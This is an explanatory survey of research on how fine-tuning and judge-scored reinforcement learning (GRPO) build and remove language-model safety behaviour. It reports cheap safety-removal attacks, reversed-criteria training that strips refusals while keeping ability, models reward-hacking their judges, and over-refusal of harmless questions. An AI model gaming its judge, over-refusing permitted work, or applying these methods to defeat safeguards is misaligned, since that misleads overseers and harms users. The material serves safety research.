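# Judge-model feedback and the removal of safety behaviour by fine-tuning

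## Safety training and the discovery that fine-tuning weakens it, 2022 to 2024

Safety behaviour is a language model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests or answer them with care. Further training can remove it. Judge-model feedback can be used both to instil safety behaviour and to remove it. In this method, a second model scores the first model's answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well. But researchers first learned how easily safety behaviour can be removed when they trained finished models to copy a few example answers, which is a simpler method.

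A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Even a small model has several billion of them. A model's refusal to help with a crime comes from the same weights as its ability to do long division, not from a separate set of rules.

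Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts, arithmetic, programming and a fair amount of unpleasant material. The resulting model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, let alone decline them, so developers train it further to act as an assistant. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of doing this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This method, together with training the model to imitate example answers, became the usual way to install safety behaviour.

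A safety-trained chatbot will explain how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. If a user asks for a message that tricks a pensioner into handing over a bank password, it declines and may add advice on spotting such messages. The model could very likely write the message, since its pretraining text contains many fraudulent letters, but safety training has taught it to refuse.

### Training by imitation

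Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which changes its weights. Companies do it to get a certain tone or format, or better results on a narrow job. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples. Someone writes a set of prompts, each with the answer the model should give, and training makes those answers more probable.

Suppose a cookery site wants short replies, and one of its examples pairs the question "How long should I boil an egg?" with the answer "About eight minutes". Treat the answer as three tokens. At first the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, computing each with the question and the earlier tokens of the answer in view. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.08. SFT minimises the negative logarithm of that number, summed over all the examples:

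loss = − Σ log p(answer | prompt)

The loss for the egg example is about 2.53. The procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. If the three probabilities are now 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, their product is 0.216 and the loss has fallen to about 1.53. After a few hundred examples, the site has a model that answers like a terse cook.

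The formula has no term for what the model did well before fine-tuning. If training on the egg example changes weights that also help the model refuse to write the phishing message, nothing in the procedure corrects for that.

Who can run such training depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, train it on their own hardware and keep the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights but may sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer then uses the altered model without seeing its weights. The provider can therefore inspect the data, set the training method and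 test the resulting model, but nobody can impose these controls on someone who trains a downloaded copy.

### The 2023 finding

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August. By October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had tested how fine-tuning affected the safety behaviour of both models in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They assembled 330 harmful requests in 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies and put them to each model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (the model carries out the request in full), and the researchers called the share of answers rated 5 the harmfulness rate. They used GPT-4's ratings only to measure the results, not to train the models. The ratings matched human judgement fairly well when the researchers checked 400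 answers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they and GPT-4 scored 0.79 when answers were sorted only into harmful and harmless, and 0.54 when all five ratings were used.

The first experiments were deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. The smallest Llama 2 chat model went from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. The models had become generally compliant rather than just memorising a few bad answers, since none of the test requests appeared in the training data. The examples did not need to look harmful either. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 87.3% with another set of ten that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag.

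The team then fine-tuned the models on two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, the sort of data a business might well use, making a single pass over each. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with the other. Llama 2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. These increases were much smaller than those the attacks produced, but a developer could cause them without meaning to. Qi and colleagues worried that the maker of a chatbot for high-school students might trust the original safety training and never test the model again.

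Other groups found similar results at about that time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several of these studies. One team undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with under $200 of computing, another needed roughly a hundred examples to undo safety training, and a third removed a closed model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning service.

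That last result became part of the argument over open weights. In a policy brief on the Qi study, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting the release of weights misses the target, since most commercial models come with fine-tuning access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* counters that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public, and can't be reversed. The claim about cost looks doubtful given a 20-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The claim about reversal is stronger, because a provider can add checks to its own service or withdraw a model, but can't recall a downloaded copy. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI of their results before publishing, and expected that some fixes might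 follow, so their GPT-3.5 figures describe the service as it stood in 2023.

### How general is the loss from ordinary data?

Results from two models and a few datasets are weak evidence for a general claim about harmless fine-tuning. Much broader work published in 2026 found more mixed results.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the largest survey in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on harmless data in 138 runs, and counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Refusal weakened in 84 runs. The kind of data mattered most. General instructions with helpful answers weakened refusal in 81 of 90 runs, while narrow task data (school maths problems and medical exam questions) did so in 3 of 48, all with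 the same model and the same maths problems. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, still refused a request for help with robbing a bank after training on maths problems, but began to answer it after training on general instructions.

The results also depend partly on chance. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, and the runs differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Even if a model's refusals survive one fine-tuning run, they might not survive another on the same data.

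Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safety. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on ordinary instructions and found that their refusals barely changed. On one standard set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 1.13 for harmfulness after training, on a scale that starts at 1. In the survey by Cao and colleagues, the same model answered 0.7% of harmful requests before training on general instructions and between 34% and 59% afterwards, and one of the datasets was closely related to the one Wang and colleagues used. The two teams used different versions of the data, numbers of examples and scoring methods, and neither tested which of these accounts for the gap. Safety loss is still common enough to be worth checking for every time a model is fine-tuned.

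Wang and colleagues also suggest why harmless-looking data can differ so much in effect. In their account, whether the examples look harmful matters less than whether learning them moves the model from refusing to answering. Even data that fully passes a content filter can train this shift, and in their experiments the shift carried over to harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that take sound as input.

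### Why ability needs its own measurement

The measures discussed so far count only how often a model complies with harmful requests. A model that agrees to every such request but gives muddled answers is much less dangerous than one that agrees and is as capable as before. Researchers call general ability on harmless tasks "utility" and usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

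The Qi study had already shown that refusal and utility can change independently. On MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality with a top score of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before fine-tuning, 7.46 after training on a hundred harmful examples, and 6.68 after one pass over harmless instructions instead. The harmful examples removed far more safety behaviour than the harmless instructions but reduced ability less. On a handful of legal tasks, the model trained on harmful examples improved at writing free text but got worse at yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

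Counting harmful answers alone can also mislead in the other direction, because a lower count may reflect a less capable model rather than a safer one. When Qi and colleagues made further passes over the harmless instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse at other tasks, including answering harmful requests. Since an answer must fully carry out the request to be rated 5, a less capable model produces fewer answers with that rating.

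Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report both quantities for harmless fine-tuning in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They compare LoRA, a lighter method that trains only a small set of added numbers, with training that can change every weight. They measure ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

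| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 ordinary examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 ordinary examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 ordinary examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 ordinary examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The model in the third row scores little better than guessing on the exam, so it would probably be of little use to anyone, including criminals, even though the middle column alone makes it look like nearly the worst case. The last row is more worrying because that model answers close to half of the harmful requests and has lost about three points of ability. Guo and colleagues describe the pattern as a collapse of safety with only mild damage to utility. That description fits the LoRA rows. It also roughly fits the other model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which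 lost under five points on MMLU after a hundred examples while its compliance rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. It fits the fall from 68.6% to 55.0% less well.

Ten safety examples were also enough to repair the loss, returning compliance with harmful requests to zero in models that had been trained on a hundred ordinary examples. A company that weakens its model by accident can therefore repair it if it checks, but this does not stop someone who wants to remove the refusals. The recovery also suggests that the training had not erased whatever refusal depends on. Cao and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method, finding that their weakened models still represented harmful requests as harmful internally.

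Studies of safety removal lean on a small group of benchmarks for utility:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH has harder problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- MMLU-Pro is a tougher successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question and more that call for reasoning.
- IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.
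- GPQA asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not be enough.

The strongest models of 2026 have little left to gain on most of these tests. That hardly matters here, because the comparison is between one model's scores before and after training, and the models are mostly small. A more serious limitation is that all of these tests use harmless questions. A model that keeps its score on GSM8K has kept its arithmetic, but researchers have to check separately whether its answers to harmful requests are any good.

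## How a judge model's scores train another model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers written in advance. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. At first, the scores were based on human judgments. Since 2022, developers have increasingly used judge models to score answers against stated criteria.

### From human labels to model judgements

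Even reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a model to score answers during training, because there are far too many for people to score each one. Developers collect human comparisons of answers beforehand, typically tens of thousands, and use them to train a preference model to predict which answers people would favour. Its predictions serve as the scores.

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without using any human labels for harmfulness. Human input on harmfulness came instead from a list of 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. One principle favours the answer that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give.

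In the first of the method's two stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that people had written to elicit harmful replies. It then criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app that doesn't exist, and the rewritten answer advises against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers to produce the starting model for the second stage, RL.

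In the second stage, the starting model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model picked the less harmful one, again using a randomly drawn principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which replaced human labels for harmlessness. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the combined data and used its scores for RL.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than a model trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, whereas the older model tended to give canned refusals. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage a little, because Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that engage with the question over evasive ones, while the labels behind the older model came from a period when crowdworkers often rewarded evasion.

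Constitutional AI used the judgements to train a preference model, which then scored answers during training. Many later projects skip the preference model and have the judge score each answer directly as training runs. This is most useful where no program can check the answer, such as when deciding whether a summary is clear.

### The GRPO loop

A raw score doesn't show whether an answer deserves reinforcement, because six out of ten might be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. The standard RL method for language models, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), deals with this by training another model to predict what score to expect. This value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes up a lot of memory and computing time.

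*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a less memory-intensive method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average score of that group serves as the expected score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this means that only two copies of the model, the one being trained and a frozen reference copy, are kept in memory instead of three.

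Training repeats the following loop:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. The judge scores every answer.
3. A short calculation turns the scores in each group into advantages. An answer's advantage is how far its score lies above or below the group's average.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more probable and answers with negative advantages less so.
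5. The updated model answers the next batch.

DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question, though later studies often use eight. This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that it uses answers the model itself currently produces. That seems to be part of why the model keeps its other abilities.

The advantage formula is short:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a council announces that it will collect bins on Wednesday instead of Monday in the holiday week, and that residents should put them out by 7 a.m. The model being trained writes four summaries of the notice, and a judge model scores them for clarity.

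| Summary | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "The council has important news for residents." | 2 | −1.34 |
| "Bin collection will be different in the holiday week." | 4 | −0.45 |
| "Bin day moves to Wednesday in the holiday week." | 6 | 0.45 |
| "Holiday week: bins out by 7 a.m. Wednesday, not Monday." | 8 | 1.34 |

The mean is 5, so the scores differ from it by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The squares of those differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. The standard deviation is the square root of 5, or about 2.24. Dividing each difference by 2.24 gives the last column.

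The update works much like supervised fine-tuning on the four summaries, except that the training program multiplies the change for each one by its advantage. This pushes the model towards the best summary, whose advantage is 1.34, and away from the worst, whose advantage is −1.34. Every token in a summary receives the same advantage, so if the best summary contains a clumsy phrase, the update reinforces that too. Over thousands of groups, such accidents should mostly cancel out.

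Only the differences between scores within a group matter. A stricter judge that gave the same summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 would produce the same advantages. The best answer in a group can get a large positive advantage even if all the answers are poor. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the last answer gets an advantage of 1.73. It gets the same advantage with scores of 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1, even though a difference of a tenth of a point may be meaningless.

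If all four summaries score 6, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group gives no learning signal, whether its answers are all excellent or all terrible. The standard deviation is also zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that GRPO programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Judges often give every answer in a group the same score. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, used GRPO to make a small Llama model safer, with eight answers to each prompt. When the judge's verdict was pass or fail, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical scores. That share fell to between 70% and 75% when the score was the judge's estimated probability of harm.

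### Keeping the model near its starting point

GRPO has two limits on how much training can change the model. The first, which comes from PPO, applies to each batch of answers. Training divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and stops rewarding the change once this ratio leaves a narrow range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in the best summary had a probability of 0.5, training on that batch gives no further reward for raising it above 0.6.

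The second brake applies to the whole run. It is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL = Σ p(token) × log [ p(token) / q(token) ]

Here p is the probability that the current model gives a token, q is the probability that the frozen starting model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Take a point in a sentence where the starting model gives "bins" and "rubbish" 0.5 each. If the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. The second shift is four times as large as the first but its penalty is about eighteen times as large, so the penalty discourages drastic changes far more than small ones.

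Put together, training tries to maximise

average of (probability ratio × advantage, within the band) − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek used 0.04. With its scores coming from a trained reward model rather than a general-purpose judge, its 7-billion-parameter maths model rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

The penalty is optional, and several recent studies leave it out. Lee and colleagues kept a weak penalty and varied its weight, β. Their Llama models ended with a typical divergence of 0.27 to 0.40 per token with β at 0.001, and 0.06 with β at 0.01 and a lower learning rate.

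### Building safety behaviour with a judge

The simplest way to train a model for safety with a judge is to reward it for refusing harmful requests. But a judge that scores only harmfulness will give the highest score to a model that refuses everything, so developers usually score helpfulness as well.

OpenAI described its version in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this breaks down when the same information could serve a hobbyist or a criminal, because the model has to guess what the user intends. They score the answer instead. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how well it keeps to OpenAI's safety policy. Another, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful it is, and a refusal can earn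 points here by explaining itself or suggesting a safe alternative. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. Detailed instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and multiplying the two gives a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview with advice on protecting a car might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for the highest reward of the three, 0.7. Adding the scores would have been riskier, since a very helpful answer could then make up for being unsafe.

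To test the method, the team trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on topics related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of answers from the version trained with the new method as safe, against 87% from the version trained on refusals. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older one in 30%, with the rest tied. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, which makes them a more independent check than the model graders that produced most of the paper's other results. Those graders found the new version slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly less severe.

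Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a commercial judge called Jev, which returns the probability that an answer is harmful. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. For harmless prompts, the reward was higher if the model didn't refuse. Before training, the model complied with 28.7% of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. After training, it complied with 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in another.

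The safer models had become worse assistants. In head-to-head comparisons on ordinary instructions, judged by another model, they beat the original only 23% and 34% of the time. Adding a helpfulness score for harmless prompts raised Llama's win rates to 59% and 53% and further reduced its compliance on HarmBench, to 1.7% and 3.3%. A Qwen model of similar size also became safer with the added score but still lost slightly more comparisons than it won.

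Unnecessary refusals were harder to fix. The original Qwen model refused 18% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. After training with both scores, it refused 70% in one run and 27% in the other, although the only planned difference between the runs was the random seed. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses it more directly by subtracting points whenever the model refuses a harmless prompt. Like GRPO, the method also ranks helpfulness within a group of answers, but it updates the weights with PPO.

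A safety score is weaker evidence of improvement when it comes from the model that supplied the training reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained a small model to score answers for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, then used the average of the four scores as the reward in GRPO. The safety score of the smallest model they trained with this reward rose from 0.42 to 0.70, but the scoring model produced both figures. Training would raise these scores whether the answers became safer or only gained features that the scoring model rewards.

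### Judge error and reward hacking

Every judge makes mistakes, but in ordinary grading they do limited damage because the person being graded usually doesn't know what they are. RL runs the same judge on tens of thousands of answers and reinforces whatever scores well. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, the model being trained will tend to produce more of that kind. This is called reward hacking. The model learns what the judge scores highly instead of what the developer wanted, and this can happen without any intention to cheat.

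This is easy to see in school arithmetic, where the right answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on GSM8K problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. The judge saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The results below are for a model with half a billion parameters, before and after 150 rounds of training.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
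|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

In the first run, the model had nearly stopped getting anything right, but a developer who watched only the middle column would think that run had gone best. Larger judges were harder to mislead than smaller ones in the same family, but size wasn't the only factor. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting 94% of answers when 21% were correct.

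The wrong answers can look plausible. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. A larger model in the same study worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution. Wang also ran the training with true correctness as the reward. The larger model then improved by about five points, while the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judge was therefore not the only reason the smaller model failed to improve, but that model's accuracy collapsed only when a judge supplied the reward.

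Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a similar experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model whose judge had the correct answer still raised its scores by filling its answers with unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. Test accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty limited this padding, as one would expect, since text full of stray brackets is very improbable under the starting model.

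Outside mathematics there is often no answer key, and it gets hard to tell improvement from hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The researchers define hacking as training that raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. To measure the two separately, they added a known bias to the score. An ordinary judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They trained the model on the total alone. In six of eight set-ups, the total kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or dropped. With a bonus for self-praise, a small model's score on a health-advice test fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a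 bonus raised it to 47.4.

Real judges have biases that nobody planted, and developers want to know which one a model will learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, find that the judge's error rate isn't enough to predict this, because a model can't learn a trick it never tries. They multiplied how often the model produced each kind of empty answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where hacking occurred, the kind with the highest product took hold first. The judge's error rate alone predicted the right kind in only six. However, they had to teach the small model these tricks beforehand to get any hacking, since it almost never produced them unprompted.

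Hacking also appeared only on hard problems, and the advantage formula may explain why. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. Honest attempts mostly fail on hard problems, so a trick that works is one of the few accepted answers and gets a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues put the average difference at about 2.6 times.

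Judges of safety have the same weakness. Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022 that too much training made their model overly harsh, or led it to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its answers to provocative prompts. On a test with human labels, the Jev judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers but never confidently flagged a harmless one. When the reward was a probability, a second judge estimated that the amount of harm slipping past the Jev judge still fell in all 11 runs. With a pass-or-fail reward from the Jev judge, it rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of answers to harmful prompts in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. Those two models' HarmBench results still improved, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed this increase.

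A common safeguard is to check progress with a second, stronger judge that isn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and treats a widening gap between the two judges' scores as the sign of hacking. The check fails where both judges make the same mistakes. Human annotators found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and when Lee and colleagues showed these to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two far more capable models, they caught only one. Ten is a small sample, and the annotators often disagreed about what counted as harmful.

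### When the judge is right and the criteria are wrong

A better judge reduces these errors but can't correct poor criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and had a panel of three leading models check the judge's marking. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of a weak judge's newly awarded marks early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

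Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the model trained under the strong judge with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers covered more ground, but they were also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the marks on the checklists were for including something, and very few were for leaving out false or irrelevant material. The paper describes the link between this imbalance and the change in the answers as a correlation, and the panel consists of models with their own biases. Still, careless marking is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the same panel made both comparisons.

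GRPO worked as designed in that experiment. It computes advantages from the judge's scores for each group of answers, so scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give the same advantages whether the judge was rating clarity, medical completeness or safety. No step in the algorithm checks whether the criteria are good, so the loop that trained Llama to refuse harmful requests can also train it to stop refusing if someone reverses the criteria.

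## Judge scores turned against safety behaviour, 2025 to early 2026

Several groups tested this reversal in 2025 and early 2026. In each study, the scorer rated answers that carried out a harmful request above those that refused or hedged. The rest of the loop was unchanged. The model still generated its own answers, so nobody had to write harmful ones for it to copy.

RL doesn't necessarily remove safety behaviour. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), models trained with RL on problems whose answers a program can check became better at reasoning, while their safety behaviour held steady or improved. The paper also cites earlier studies in which RL on ordinary tasks weakened safety. The evidence is therefore mixed, but it suggests that what the scorer rewards matters more than the use of RL.

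### Supervised and score-based training compared

*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of training. The paper was first released in August 2025 and appeared at CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026. It is mainly about a defence, but the researchers began by measuring the threat. They removed the safety behaviour of three models, in four separate runs each: the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model from the French company Mistral.

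One run used GRPO with scores from a small reward model, which had been trained on safe and unsafe answers to return a number for harmfulness. The other three used supervised fine-tuning on harmful example answers, with small, medium and large weight updates. Every run used the same two processors and took between 30 and 55 minutes. Because the scorer was not a large language model applying written criteria, this experiment tests training on scores in general more than the use of a judge model.

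Feng and colleagues then put two standard sets of harmful requests to the models, HarmBench and the smaller StrongREJECT, and had a separate classifier decide which answers were unsafe. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8% | 5.8% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% |
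| Supervised, small steps | 22.8% | 30.0% | 87.6% | 70.8% | 57.1% |
| Supervised, medium steps | 38.3% | 65.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
| Supervised, large steps | 44.0% | 68.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 45.8% |
| Score-based | 45.0% | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 57.1% |

The GSM8K test had 500 problems, so the fall from 89.4% to 89.2% amounts to one more wrong answer.

Supervised fine-tuning makes every feature of the example answers more probable, including their wording, length and mistakes as well as their willingness to comply. Large steps teach the model to comply, but they also replace some of what it could do before. Small steps leave its abilities nearly intact, along with much of its safety behaviour. None of the step sizes that Feng and colleagues tried removed the safety behaviour while preserving the model's abilities. Score-based training removed more safety behaviour than any of the supervised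 runs and barely reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's performance on these tests.

Some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning may be to how the model answers rather than to what it can do. After training with medium steps, the Qwen model solved 61% of the competition problems in MATH but only 33% of the much easier problems in GSM8K. If it had lost the ability to do arithmetic, it should have done badly on both.

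A study of harmless fine-tuning points to one possible cause. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, trained three small models on short answers about new facts from biomedical and engineering texts. The models began giving short answers to everything. Their typical solution to a MATH problem shrank from 242 words to 42, and their accuracy fell by 28 points. When asked for an all-lowercase letter telling a friend to vote, one model wrote 155 words before fine-tuning. Afterwards it wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter, despite the instruction.

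If the harmful example answers that Feng and colleagues used taught a similar habit, better examples might have done less damage. The amount of data may also matter, because the supervised runs used almost four times as many examples, even though the researchers matched the computing time of the two kinds of training.

The trade-off was also weaker in the Ministral model. Supervised training with small steps raised its unsafe answers on StrongREJECT from 20.1% to 69.0%, while its GSM8K score rose slightly, from 73.0% to 74.2%. The model lost about three points on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Score-based training produced more unsafe answers (83.7%) and preserved capabilities better, with slight gains in maths and a loss of about one point on MMLU-Pro. But on the smallest model, score-based training lowered the score on each maths test by about two points.

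Feng and colleagues checked whether the models' harmful answers were correct. They took an existing test of specialist knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm and reworded its questions to make the malicious purpose explicit. The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 15% right, presumably because it refused most of the questions. After score-based training, it got 65% right. The three supervised versions got 30%, 52% and 12%.

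The last of those figures is for the version trained with large steps. It gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the StrongREJECT requests, but it answered fewer of the specialist questions correctly than the original model, which refuses. It would therefore give little help with a difficult crime.

### A second comparison with a less tidy result

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, made a similar comparison on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this time with a large language model as the judge. They rated answers from 1 to 5, as Qi and colleagues had done in 2023. The share of answers that received a 5 was 85% after supervised training and 96% after score-based training, averaged over the five models and two sets of harmful requests. The supervised models often kept a disclaimer or avoided a direct answer, while the score-based ones treated harmful requests as routine questions.

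The utility results were less consistent. The table gives combined accuracy on GSM8K and two simple tasks, classifying film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Score-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
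| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% |

Supervised training clearly reduced accuracy only in the two Llama models, and score-based training lowered the accuracy of one of them by almost six points. The DeepSeek model gained more than eight points with both kinds of training. Learning to comply with harmful requests is unlikely to have improved its arithmetic, so it may have started giving answers in a format that the tests could parse.

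Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, supervised training with medium steps lowered its GSM8K score by 56 points. In the one by Liu and colleagues, its combined accuracy on three tasks fell by only 0.2 points, so no single task could have dropped by 56 points unless the other two improved enormously. Supervised training can therefore remove much of a model's safety behaviour without severely damaging its other abilities. The two studies are more consistent in showing that training on scores removes more safety behaviour than supervised training does.

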